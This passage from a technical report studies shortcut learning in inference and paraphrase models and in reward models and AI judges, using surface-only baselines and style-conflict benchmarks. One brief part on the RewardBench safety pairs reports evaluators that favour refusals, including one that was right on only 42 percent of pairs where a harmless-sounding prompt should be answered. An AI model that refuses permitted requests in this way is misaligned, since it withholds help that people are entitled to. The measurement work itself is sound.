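Some of this improvement came from learning the templates. The researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the added data. When they left out examples whose passive premise entails the hypothesis but kept those whose passive premise does not, BERT scored 0 percent on the omitted type, probably because it had learned to reject every hypothesis that followed a passive premise. The training partly carried over to an outside set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"). Accuracy on the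 conflict items there rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

Results from reading comprehension suggest that a few counterexamples are often not enough. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of conflict items in their training sets from 0 to 100 percent. For three shortcuts, scores on aligned and conflict items became equal only when conflict items made up 70, 80 and 90 percent of the training set, respectively. For two others, scores on aligned items stayed higher at nearly every setting. An even split did not close the gap for any of the five shortcuts, though equal scores may be too strict a target if the conflict items are harder.

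### Repeated training runs

BERT's score of 16 percent on overlap conflict items came from one training run. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT. The copies averaged 28 percent on these items, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the original run was about one standard deviation below average.

The copies' MNLI scores did not reveal these differences, and looking at individual MNLI answers would not have helped much. On average, two copies agreed on the label for 93.1 percent of the items. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items and wrong on another 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels, but others are natural conflict items. In one of these, Ca'daan leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud in the premise, and the hypothesis swaps the two names.

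No copy scored above 4 percent on non-entailed passives or above 14 percent on subsequence conflict items. Training several copies and keeping the one that did best on HANS could therefore improve accuracy on subject-object swaps, where the copies varied widely, but would barely improve it on passives.

### PAWS

Paraphrase detection has a similar weakness. A model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the obvious shortcut is to say yes when they share most of their words. The standard dataset, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs in it with exactly the same words in a different order, and 80 percent of those were paraphrases. The other 20 percent, about 200 pairs, were conflict items. They made up about 0.05 percent of the dataset, close to the figure for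 lexical overlap in MNLI.

The researchers built a dataset of 108,463 pairs to fill the gap. They swapped words of the same type within a sentence, turning "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York", and used a language model to discard unnatural results. This mostly produced pairs with different meanings, so they also translated sentences into German and back to get more paraphrases with high overlap. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

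BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5 percent on QQP and 33.5 percent on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31 percent of those pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have scored about the same. The other five models scored between 29 and 39 percent.

Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0 percent and left its QQP score at 90.5 percent. The same pairs raised the PAWS score of a model that ignores word order by only one point, to 30.0 percent. Both models had scored poorly on PAWS before the pairs were added, but for different reasons. BERT could represent the difference in meaning but had not learned to use it, whereas the simpler model could not represent it.

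### Current language models

Large language models do much better on HANS than the models of 2019, at least when given only instructions. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 91 percent on MNLI and 82 percent on HANS. Half of the HANS items are conflict items, so GPT-4o must have scored at least 64 percent on those, compared with an average of about 15 percent for the 100 BERT copies.

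Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, scored the two halves separately for models of the time. They also tried putting three example items from MNLI in the prompt. Accuracy on the conflict items was as follows:

| Model and prompt | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
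| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 mostly no longer relied on the overlap rule, so it would probably have handled the word swaps in PAWS well too. By contrast, Llama 2 with three examples in its prompt labeled nearly every HANS item an entailment, including almost all the conflict items. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items was 57.7 percent without the examples and 57.8 percent with them.

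Three examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the rule, so they may have made it more likely to answer "entailment" in general. HANS alone can't distinguish these explanations, because every aligned item is labeled "entailment" and every conflict item is labeled "non-entailment". The unchanged MNLI score rules out the extreme case, in which the model always gives the same answer, because it would then have scored 33 percent on that balanced set.

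The same feature of HANS can make a model look better than it is. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose from 82 to 87 percent, and its MNLI score fell from 91 to 75 percent. They attribute both changes to a greater tendency to answer "not entailed", because the added material exaggerated small differences in wording. A higher score on conflict items is a sign of improvement only if accuracy on the aligned items does not fall.

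Small models trained on MNLI still do badly on overlap conflict items, as they did in 2019. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering shortcuts, reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 84.6 percent on MNLI and 9.5 percent on these items. Training it to avoid the shortcuts the method found raised the conflict score to 54.3 percent, with a spread of 19 points over three runs. The MNLI score fell to 83.7 percent, so anyone choosing by MNLI score alone would have kept the model that does worse on conflict items.

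The cues in the hypotheses also still affect recent models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. Models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36 to 72 percent of it on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both (43 and 38 percent), but the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

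The models might have memorized MNLI's items, since the dataset is old and widely copied. To test this, the researchers made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. The advantage reversed when the researchers instead removed function words such as "not", which carry many of the cues. Memorization can't explain that result. The experiment shows that the models can use the cues when most of the content is gone, but not how much they rely on them when the sentences are intact.

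### Why evaluators inherit the problem

A reward model is more like the BERT classifiers than like GPT-4o answering from instructions, because it learns the task from a fixed set of labelled examples and its developers usually test it on held-out pairs from similar sources. Its base model is much stronger than BERT, but PAWS showed that a model can be capable of telling two meanings apart and still not do so, because its training data rarely required it to. Judges usually aren't trained this way, which should protect them from some of this problem. The Llama 2 result suggests caution with prompts that include sample verdicts, since a few examples can drastically change conflict accuracy without affecting the overall score.

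Newer data can also have stronger cues than the old datasets. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote new hypotheses for part of SNLI in place of the crowd workers. BERT classifiers that saw only these hypotheses were 86 to 96 percent accurate, compared with 67 to 69 percent for earlier classifiers on the original data. BERT is a stronger classifier, which may explain some of the difference. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the models used much the same strategies as the crowd workers.

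This matters for evaluators because language models now write many of the responses in preference data. Dataset builders can remove some cues by instructing the models, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did when they told theirs to avoid negation in contradictions, but this only works for cues the builders already know about.

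## What surface rules score on evaluator benchmarks

Researchers can check a benchmark for cues without knowing in advance what the cues are. For the inference datasets, they did this by training classifiers without the premise. For an evaluator benchmark, they can use a rule or small classifier that takes only surface features of the responses as input, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Its accuracy is the surface-only baseline, which they can compute before testing any evaluator. If the rule or classifier answers every item, it is itself a shortcut, and the benchmark's conflict share relative to it is one minus the baseline.

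A surface rule's score can sometimes be calculated from the mix of pairs in a benchmark. The safety section of *RewardBench* has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the prompt is harmful and the correct response refuses or gives some other harmless answer. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds harmful and the correct response answers it. The rule "prefer the refusal" therefore gets about 66 percent of the pairs right without using the prompt. Some evaluators seem to follow this rule. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, for example, was right on 81 to 93 percent of pairs in each of the four subsets where the model should refuse, but on only 42 percent of the pairs where it should answer.

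### How the audit works

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, audited five public sets of labels that researchers use to test evaluators, alongside a study of how judges react to small edits. They fixed three predictors in advance, so that results from different benchmarks would be comparable:

- The first sees only the number of words in a response.
- The second sees ten numbers, including length, counts of punctuation marks and line breaks, and the rates of digits, capital letters, hedges ("may", "likely") and universal words ("all", "never").
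- The third sees sequences of three to five characters. It can pick up fragments of words, and so a little of the content.

This list comes from the paper's appendix. The main text instead describes the third predictor as one that predicts how a response was generated. All three are logistic regressions that take the responses, but not the prompt, as input. The researchers did not tune them, because tuning would make the baseline depend on how much effort they put into it.

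The audit divides the items into five parts, fits each predictor on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set. Items from the same source document always go into the same part. Otherwise a predictor could get labels right by matching a document's topic or phrasing to items it was fitted on, instead of using a general surface cue.

The score is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

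$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

When a predictor chooses between two responses in random order, chance accuracy is 50 percent and $\kappa$ is $2A - 1$. The baseline is the best score among the three predictors.

Finally, the researchers shuffle the labels within each group and refit the predictors on the same folds. Shuffled labels contain nothing to learn, so a score well above zero would mean the procedure leaks information. In the paired tests, kappa under this label-permutation null never exceeded 0.026, which corresponds to 51.3 percent accuracy.

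### Results

| Label set | Source of the labels | Kappa, one response | Kappa, two responses | Accuracy, two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | role in the pair | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | role in the pair | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | role in the pair | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench | human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | human ratings | 0.068 | – | – |
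| Comparison set | role in the pair | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

HelpSteer2 has no paired result because it rates responses one at a time. Some of the same researchers built the comparison set, which consists of generated text about scientific claims. Its labels follow directly from how each response was generated, and the preferred responses fall within a narrow range of lengths. A judge could agree with nearly all of these labels without understanding the claims.

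Surface rules score closest to chance on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues wrote both the correct and the incorrect responses in several styles, so surface features give little indication of which response is correct.

A baseline of 62.4 percent is well above chance, but it is too low to explain the scores of the best evaluators. In the simple model from earlier, an evaluator follows the shortcut with probability $s$ and otherwise judges the substance. If the shortcut alone has accuracy $B$, then even an evaluator whose own judgement is perfect scores at most $1 - s(1-B)$. This puts a limit on $s$:

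$$s \le \frac{1-A}{1-B}$$

A score of 94 percent on RewardBench limits an evaluator's $s$ to 0.06/0.376, or about 0.16. The same score on the comparison set would put no limit on $s$.

The limit applies only to this classifier, and it is rough because the two figures weight the benchmark differently. The audit counts all 2,985 pairs equally, so the reasoning section carries 48 percent of the weight, compared with only 22 percent in the original RewardBench score. A baseline for the leaderboard should use the leaderboard's own weights. Separate baselines for each section would also help, since a cue could be strong in the chat pairs and almost absent from the code pairs.

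### The length control in RewardBench

Reward models tend to favor longer responses. To counter this, *RewardBench* reports making the chosen responses "either a similar length or shorter than the rejected responses", and it checks this by comparing their average lengths in each subset. It also includes a subset of 95 prompts built to control length, with chosen responses from Llama 2 Chat 70B (1,790 characters on average) and rejected ones from the weaker Guanaco 13B (1,774).

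Chosen and rejected responses can have the same average length and still differ in length in a way that predicts which was chosen. Suppose the chosen response is 10 words shorter in nine pairs and 90 words longer in the tenth. The average lengths are equal, but picking the shorter response is right 90 percent of the time. The designers acknowledged that the question needed more detailed statistical tests.

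Chen and colleagues compared lengths pair by pair and found that the chosen response was longer in only 40.3 percent of pairs. They conclude that "prefer the shorter" is right on the remaining 59.7 percent, so the control had reversed the cue instead of removing it. They describe the control as requiring that no chosen response be longer than the rejected response, but it cannot have worked that way if 40.3 percent of chosen responses were longer. The original paper checked only average lengths.

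The 59.7 percent is also an upper limit, because it counts any pairs of equal length as correct. Such pairs may be fairly common, since a third of the benchmark is code pairs that often differ by only one or two tokens (words or parts of words). If a tenth of all pairs were equal in length and the rule guessed at random on those, it would be right 54.7 percent of the time.

RewardBench favors shorter responses, while open preference datasets tend to favor longer ones. Suppose two evaluators judge substance equally well and follow a length rule on 30 percent of items, one preferring shorter responses and the other longer ones. If no pairs are equal in length, the first scores 0.3 × (59.7 − 40.3), or about 6 points, higher. RewardBench would therefore make the newer reward models that prefer shorter responses look better than models with an equally strong preference for longer ones.

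A benchmark can also favor longer responses. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long answers, reports that short responses are more common among the rejected ones. It notes that detail matters in long-form writing and that longer responses often contain more useful information. The paper gives the length distributions of chosen and rejected responses, but a length rule's accuracy can't be calculated from them because it depends on how the lengths compare within each item.

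### One response or two

A predictor that sees two responses can compare them, while one that sees a single response can use only absolute cues, such as "responses over 300 words are usually good". Suppose response lengths range from 50 to 1,000 words, and the chosen response is always 20 words shorter than the rejected one. A predictor could then learn almost nothing from the length of a single response, but it could identify the chosen response in every pair by picking the shorter one. An audit therefore has to use the same format the benchmark uses to score evaluators.

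Chen and colleagues use MT-Bench as their main example. They compare a score of 0.30 for single responses with 67.4 percent for pairs, but the first number is a kappa and the second an accuracy. On the kappa scale, the scores are 0.300 and 0.348, a much smaller difference than it first appears. The two tests also cover different data. The 6,710 single responses would make 3,355 pairs, but the paired test has only 2,575, perhaps because it leaves out tied votes.

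In the table, RM-Bench looks slightly easier to predict than RewardBench 2 with single responses (0.221 against 0.200) but is much harder to predict with pairs (0.095 against 0.248). RewardBench also scores lower with pairs than with single responses, while RewardBench 2 scores higher, so neither format is always the more cautious choice.

The paired audit is the right one for reward models as well as for pairwise judges. Reward models read one response at a time, but the benchmark compares the two scores. A reward model that returned the negative of the word count would score the shorter response higher in every pair. The single-response audit suits evaluators that give each response a grade or a pass/fail verdict.

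### Validation power

How much room a baseline leaves for evaluators to show real judgement depends on how well people can do. Chen and colleagues call this room the validation power of a set of labels:

$$\text{validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

Here $a_{\text{human}}$ is the human ceiling, meaning how well people agree with the labels, and $a_{\text{surface}}$ is the surface-only baseline. Both must be measured in the same format. If the difference is close to zero, even high agreement with the labels does not measure an evaluator's judgement, because a predictor that uses only surface features does about as well as people do.

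The same surface baseline score can be harmless on one benchmark and serious on another, depending on the highest accuracy an evaluator can reach. *RewardBench* reports that accuracy on older preference test sets tops out at 60 to 70 percent because annotators disagree. If the ceiling is 70 percent, an evaluator can beat a surface baseline of 62 percent by at most 8 points. If people have verified the answers and the ceiling is near 100 percent, it can beat the same baseline by about 38.

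Chen and colleagues do not report human ceilings for the sets they audited, so their results cannot yet be used to calculate validation power. Their surface baselines are minimum figures because they used deliberately weak predictors. Richer surface features could only raise the baselines and reduce validation power.

### Picking one response out of four

RewardBench 2 needs a different baseline because five of its six domains use one correct response and three wrong ones per prompt, so chance is 25 percent. Those five are factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety and focus (staying on topic). The sixth, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The ties score depends on whether every right answer outranks every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The benchmark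 has 1,865 prompts in total, and the overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

Chance is 50 percent with two responses and 25 percent with four, so an evaluator that is 60 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score gets 80 percent with two and 70 percent with four. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, and the lower chance level may account for part of that drop.

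The audit split RewardBench 2 into pairs, so its 62.4 percent is not a baseline for the published score, and that figure alone is not enough to calculate one. For example, if the correct response were always the second shortest of the four, "prefer the shorter" would get two out of three pairs right but never pick the correct response from all four. For a rough estimate, suppose that surface scores follow bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong responses, and that the four scores are independent. A rule that gets 62.4 percent of pairs right would then pick the correct response about 38 percent of the time.

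A judge that sees all four responses at once could also use a new shortcut, picking the odd one out. In the focus domain, Malik and colleagues combined one ordinary response, which was the correct one, with three wrong ones that a model had written for slightly altered prompts. A judge could exploit any difference in style that results from these separate origins, but a reward model that scores each response separately could not compare them. Malik and colleagues tested judges both by having them choose among the four and by having them rate each response separately, and reported whichever method gave the better score, so an audit would have to cover both formats.

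Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave language models the answer choices without the question. One item listed Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling, which is much closer to doing the task. Balepur and colleagues therefore count an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly without the question and fail to guess what the question was.

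The same ambiguity would arise if a judge picked the better response without seeing the prompt, since it might have inferred the prompt from the responses. A rule based on word counts and punctuation cannot infer the prompt, so its successes are easier to interpret, but it will miss any shortcut that requires reading the responses.

### A benchmark with a published style check

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether evaluators can recognize what a particular user wants, and it includes a surface audit. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each of the 2,830 pairs, one to meet the user's personal criteria and the other to avoid them. This procedure could easily leave stylistic differences between the two responses.

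To look for them, the researchers trained two small classifiers. One used the frequency of each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures of style: length, number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. Across the benchmark's three domains, the classifiers were 61.4 to 65.0 percent accurate. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.8 to 99.1 percent when given the user's criteria. The better classifier in each domain was about 33 to 35 points below that ceiling, which comes from a model, not from people.

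The 65 percent figure is higher than the 62.4 percent that Chen and colleagues treat as a problem in RewardBench, though Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone cannot reliably identify the chosen response. The 65 percent is also close to what real evaluators score on this benchmark without the user's criteria. Six standard reward models averaged between 54 and 71 percent, and the two style classifiers averaged about 64.

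The paper does not specify whether the classifiers took one response or two as input. If they took one, the paired baseline could be higher. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a classifier that labels about 65 percent of single responses correctly would pick the better of two about 71 percent of the time, matching the best of the six reward models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reward models, because the classifiers trained on examples from the benchmark and could learn patterns specific to it. In a more direct test of the reward models, Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase every response, and average accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points for any of the six. This is good evidence that the reward models do not depend on particular wording, but weaker evidence that they do not depend on length, since a paraphrase can be as long as the original.

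### Whether evaluators use the cues

As with the hypothesis-only tests, a high baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that any evaluator uses it. On MT-Bench, for example, surface features predict 67.4 percent of the human votes, yet Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and the verdicts of 21 judges. These results are compatible because a feature can predict the human votes without affecting the judges' verdicts. The judges might also use other surface features, since the 67.4 percent comes from the best of three predictors, which may not depend on length.

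An evaluator also needs some way to learn the cue. When Chen and colleagues fitted a surface predictor on one set of labels and tested it on another, kappa was only 0.157 in one case and 0.109 in the other. Only two of the 20 possible combinations had labels similar enough to test, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that much of what the predictors learned was specific to each set. An evaluator that never trained on similar data would have little opportunity to learn these patterns, while a reward model whose training pairs came from the same models and prompts as the benchmark would have more.

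Human votes raise another difficulty, because style may be part of what people want. Chen and colleagues found that the MT-Bench votes were easier to predict from surface features than the labels of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench. They had expected human votes to be harder to predict than labels that follow from how responses were generated, and they acknowledge that voters may prefer longer answers. If so, an evaluator that favors length on MT-Bench is partly reproducing the voters' preference, and lowering the benchmark's surface-only baseline would mean discarding real votes. Separating a taste for style from a judgement of quality requires votes on responses with the same content in different styles. Soumik's test of Markdown against plain prose did this, but his human sample was too small to settle the question.

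## Splitting a reward-model benchmark by whether style agrees with correctness

A surface-only baseline shows how much an evaluator could gain from a shortcut. To measure how much a particular evaluator loses when the shortcut fails, researchers can stratify the benchmark, scoring aligned and conflict items separately. This requires enough conflict items, which researchers can write, as they did for RM-Bench, or select from existing human votes. The two methods give quite different scores for the same reward models, partly for reasons unrelated to style.

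### How RM-Bench is built

Liu and colleagues started with pairs of one correct and one wrong response. They made the wrong response differently in each domain:

- Chat. GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into its own answer. Its prompt contained 23 worked examples, such as one that moves the city of Changchun to the wrong province. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the error had gone in.
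- Math and code. GPT-4o answered each problem several times. The researchers kept one right and one wrong answer, which they told apart with known solutions or unit tests (automatic checks of what a program does).
- Safety. For harmful requests, the correct response is a refusal and the wrong one is a harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama. For harmless requests that sound alarming, the correct response is an answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious.

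Except for harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong response to each prompt, so a reward model can't tell them apart by which model wrote them. These originals are detailed and use Markdown. GPT-4o then produced two plainer versions of each, one without the Markdown and one shortened to a summary. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, which make nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong response.

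The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for math and 441 for safety. The styles differ in length much more in chat than in code. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed plain-text ones 351. In code, the averages are 503 and 628, so the short answers are about four-fifths as long as the detailed ones.

### Reading the matrix

The nine pairs form a 3 × 3 matrix of accuracies. Liu and colleagues published this one for the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM on chat, using an earlier set of 183 prompts:

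| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: short | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Correct answer: detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Correct answer: detailed, Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where the styles match, and Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above it. For the shortcut "prefer the longer, more formatted answer", these three groups are the aligned, neutral and conflict items, respectively. FsfairX scores 93.3 on Easy, 72.1 on Normal and 18.6 on Hard. All three scores come from the same questions and inserted errors, so differences in topic cannot explain the gap of almost 75 points between Easy and Hard.

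RM-Bench gives the three scores equal weight, for an average of 61.3. A benchmark made only of Easy and Hard pairs could report almost anything between 18.6 and 93.3, depending on its conflict share:

$$c = 0.10:\quad 0.90 \times 93.26 + 0.10 \times 18.58 = 85.8$$

$$c = 0.50:\quad 0.50 \times 93.26 + 0.50 \times 18.58 = 55.9$$

The Normal score helps explain why FsfairX fails. In the simple model from earlier, the Easy and Hard scores give $s = 0.75$ for reliance on the shortcut and $k = 0.73$ for accuracy on the substance. FsfairX should then score about 73 on Normal pairs, where the styles match, and it scores 72. If it used style only when it could not judge the substance, it would guess on most Normal pairs and score about 56. FsfairX can apparently often tell the right answer from the wrong one, but style outweighs correctness when the two disagree. This is plausible for a model that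 outputs a single number, since a tenfold difference in length can easily move the score more than one wrong word does.

The model preferred the short correct answer to the detailed wrong one on only 7 of the 183 prompts, and to the Markdown version of the wrong one on only 4. When the correct answer was detailed and in plain text and the wrong one had Markdown, the model did about as well as chance. Length therefore seems to cause most of the errors. The Hard score of 18.6 averages these three results, so it hides how much worse the model did when the wrong answer was much longer.

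The diagonal is not perfectly neutral either. In chat, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens, 55 more than detailed correct ones, while short answers average 40 tokens whether correct or wrong. This may partly explain why FsfairX scores 84 on pairs of short answers and 66 on pairs of detailed ones, though errors may also be harder to spot in longer text.

### Scores since 2024

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 70.1, but scored 46.6 on Hard, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing. Of the 20 models with the highest averages, seven scored above 50 on Hard.

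The next generation did much better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, mostly on the same 26 million preference pairs, which people and language models had checked and filtered. An experimental version, marked "40M", also trained on pairs the filter had rejected, with their labels reversed.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
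|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 |
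| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

The best models in the series have nearly closed the gap, while the three smallest score between 55 and 60 on Hard. All of them score above 90 on Easy, so a benchmark with few conflict items would barely separate them. Size does not fully explain the differences on Hard, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models were trained on the same data but score 16 points apart.

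As with HANS, a high score on the conflict items does not by itself show that a model ignores style. SOLAR had one of the two highest Hard scores of 2024, but it did worse on Easy than on Hard, which suggests a preference for plainer answers. Attempts to remove a style preference can push a model in that direction. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), existing methods consistently lowered Easy scores while raising Hard ones, and length corrections often had a similar effect on RewardBench when its items were split by length. When Wang and colleagues retrained a model on reweighted data, its Easy score fell and its Hard score rose by about 14 points each, leaving the average almost unchanged.

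Many papers publish only averages. Two from November 2026, *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), report RM-Bench accuracy by domain, averaged over the three difficulty levels. Such an average can hide a large difference in Hard scores. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 comparison, two older models, Internlm2-20b-reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, average 72.1 and 72.2 but score 62.8 and 47.8 on Hard.

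The Hard score is also an average over domains. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.9 on Hard in chat, 30.7 in code and 28.4 in math. Its overall Hard score was 46.6, which implies a score of about 93 in safety, where the two responses differ in far more than one detail.

Researchers weight the domains differently. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on editing reward models to reduce such biases, reports a Hard score of 58.3 for InternLM2-7B-Reward, which scored 45.1 in the original RM-Bench paper. The higher score comes from the weighting rather than an improvement in the model. Its domain scores average 46.9 with equal weights, as in the original paper, and 58.3 when weighted by number of prompts, because math and safety, its two best domains, make up 73 percent of the prompts. The Skywork-Reward-V2 scores also seem to be weighted by number of prompts, so small differences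 between those rows and the 2024 rows mean little, but a rise from 46.6 to 86.5 is far too large for the weighting to explain.

### Contamination

High scores on a public benchmark could also come from test items in the training data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) raises this concern about both RewardBench and RM-Bench, since language models generated their data. Many RM-Bench prompts also come from widely copied public sets, such as the MATH collection of competition problems.

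Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who developed the models, removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for runs as short as five words, used a language model to discard chance matches such as stock phrases, and found no real contamination. The search was careful, but it could miss paraphrased items, and it did not cover the text used to train the underlying Llama and Qwen models.

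Preference data sometimes overlaps with test sets. Liu, Miao and colleagues filtered an older Skywork preference set against their three test sets and removed 10,154 of its 77,004 usable pairs, about 13 percent. Some of these were probably chance matches, and a shared prompt does not reveal which response is correct.

The scores are some evidence against contamination as the main explanation. Any leaked pairs would have been available to every model in the series, yet most of the models still had gaps of more than 20 points. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters also beat its Qwen counterpart on the other six benchmarks in the comparison. But a larger model might memorize more, so a better test would be a new version of RM-Bench with fresh prompts. Liu and colleagues designed their procedure to be easy to rerun with newer language models.

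### Conflict items from real votes

Liu, Miao and colleagues also built a conflict set from existing, unedited responses. They used 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They kept English conversations with a single user message, no code and a clear winner. From those, they selected the pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown. They sampled 1,000 of these pairs and named the set Arena-StyleConflict.

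They tested five reward models before making any edits:

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard, all domains | RM-Bench Hard, chat only | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 31.5 | 22.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 16.5 | 20.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3 | 19.1 | 50.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| Mean | 52.5 | 26.0 | 32.8 |

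The average falls from 52.5 on RM-Bench Hard to 32.8 on the real votes in Arena-StyleConflict, and the Skywork model falls from 60.0 to 22.9. The chat column of RM-Bench is a fairer comparison, because Arena-StyleConflict consists of chat conversations and has no code. Four of the five models score higher on the real votes than in that column, so the drop in the average is weak evidence that RM-Bench badly understates the problem.

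The Skywork model is the exception, at 31.5 against 22.9. Its chat score comes from 129 prompts, each used in three Hard pairs. If a model tends to get all three pairs right or all three wrong, the standard error is about 4 points, so the difference is only about two standard errors.

InternLM2-7B-Reward has the largest difference, 19.1 against 50.7. One possible reason is that the length cue is stronger in the Hard cells for chat. In two of those three cells, the wrong answer is at least about ten times as long as the correct one, while a ratio of 1.3 is enough for inclusion in Arena-StyleConflict. A model could be misled by extreme differences in length but not by modest ones. FsfairX showed this pattern in its matrix, scoring 2 to 4 percent in the two cells with extreme differences and 50 percent in the third, where the wrong answer is only about 1.4 times as long.

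### Why label errors gather among conflict items

Real votes have another problem, which is easiest to see with an evaluator that never makes a mistake. Suppose that the shortcut fails on a share $c$ of items, and that a share $e$ of all labels are wrong at random. An item can look like a conflict item for two reasons. It may be a true conflict item with the right label, which happens with probability $c(1-e)$, or a true aligned item with the wrong label, with probability $(1-c)e$. The share of apparent conflict items that are mislabeled is therefore

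$$m = \frac{(1-c)\,e}{c\,(1-e) + (1-c)\,e}$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $e = 0.05$, both terms in the denominator equal 0.0475, so half of the apparent conflict items are mislabeled. A perfect evaluator would score 50 percent on them. It would score 99.7 percent on the apparent aligned items, because very few of those are true conflict items. Its shortcut gap would therefore be almost 50 points even though it doesn't use the shortcut.

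The problem is worst when true conflict items are rare. A perfect evaluator's score on the apparent conflict items would be:

| True conflict share | 1% label errors | 5% label errors | 10% label errors | 20% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 | 50 | 32 | 17 |
| 20% | 96 | 83 | 69 | 50 |
| 40% | 99 | 93 | 86 | 73 |

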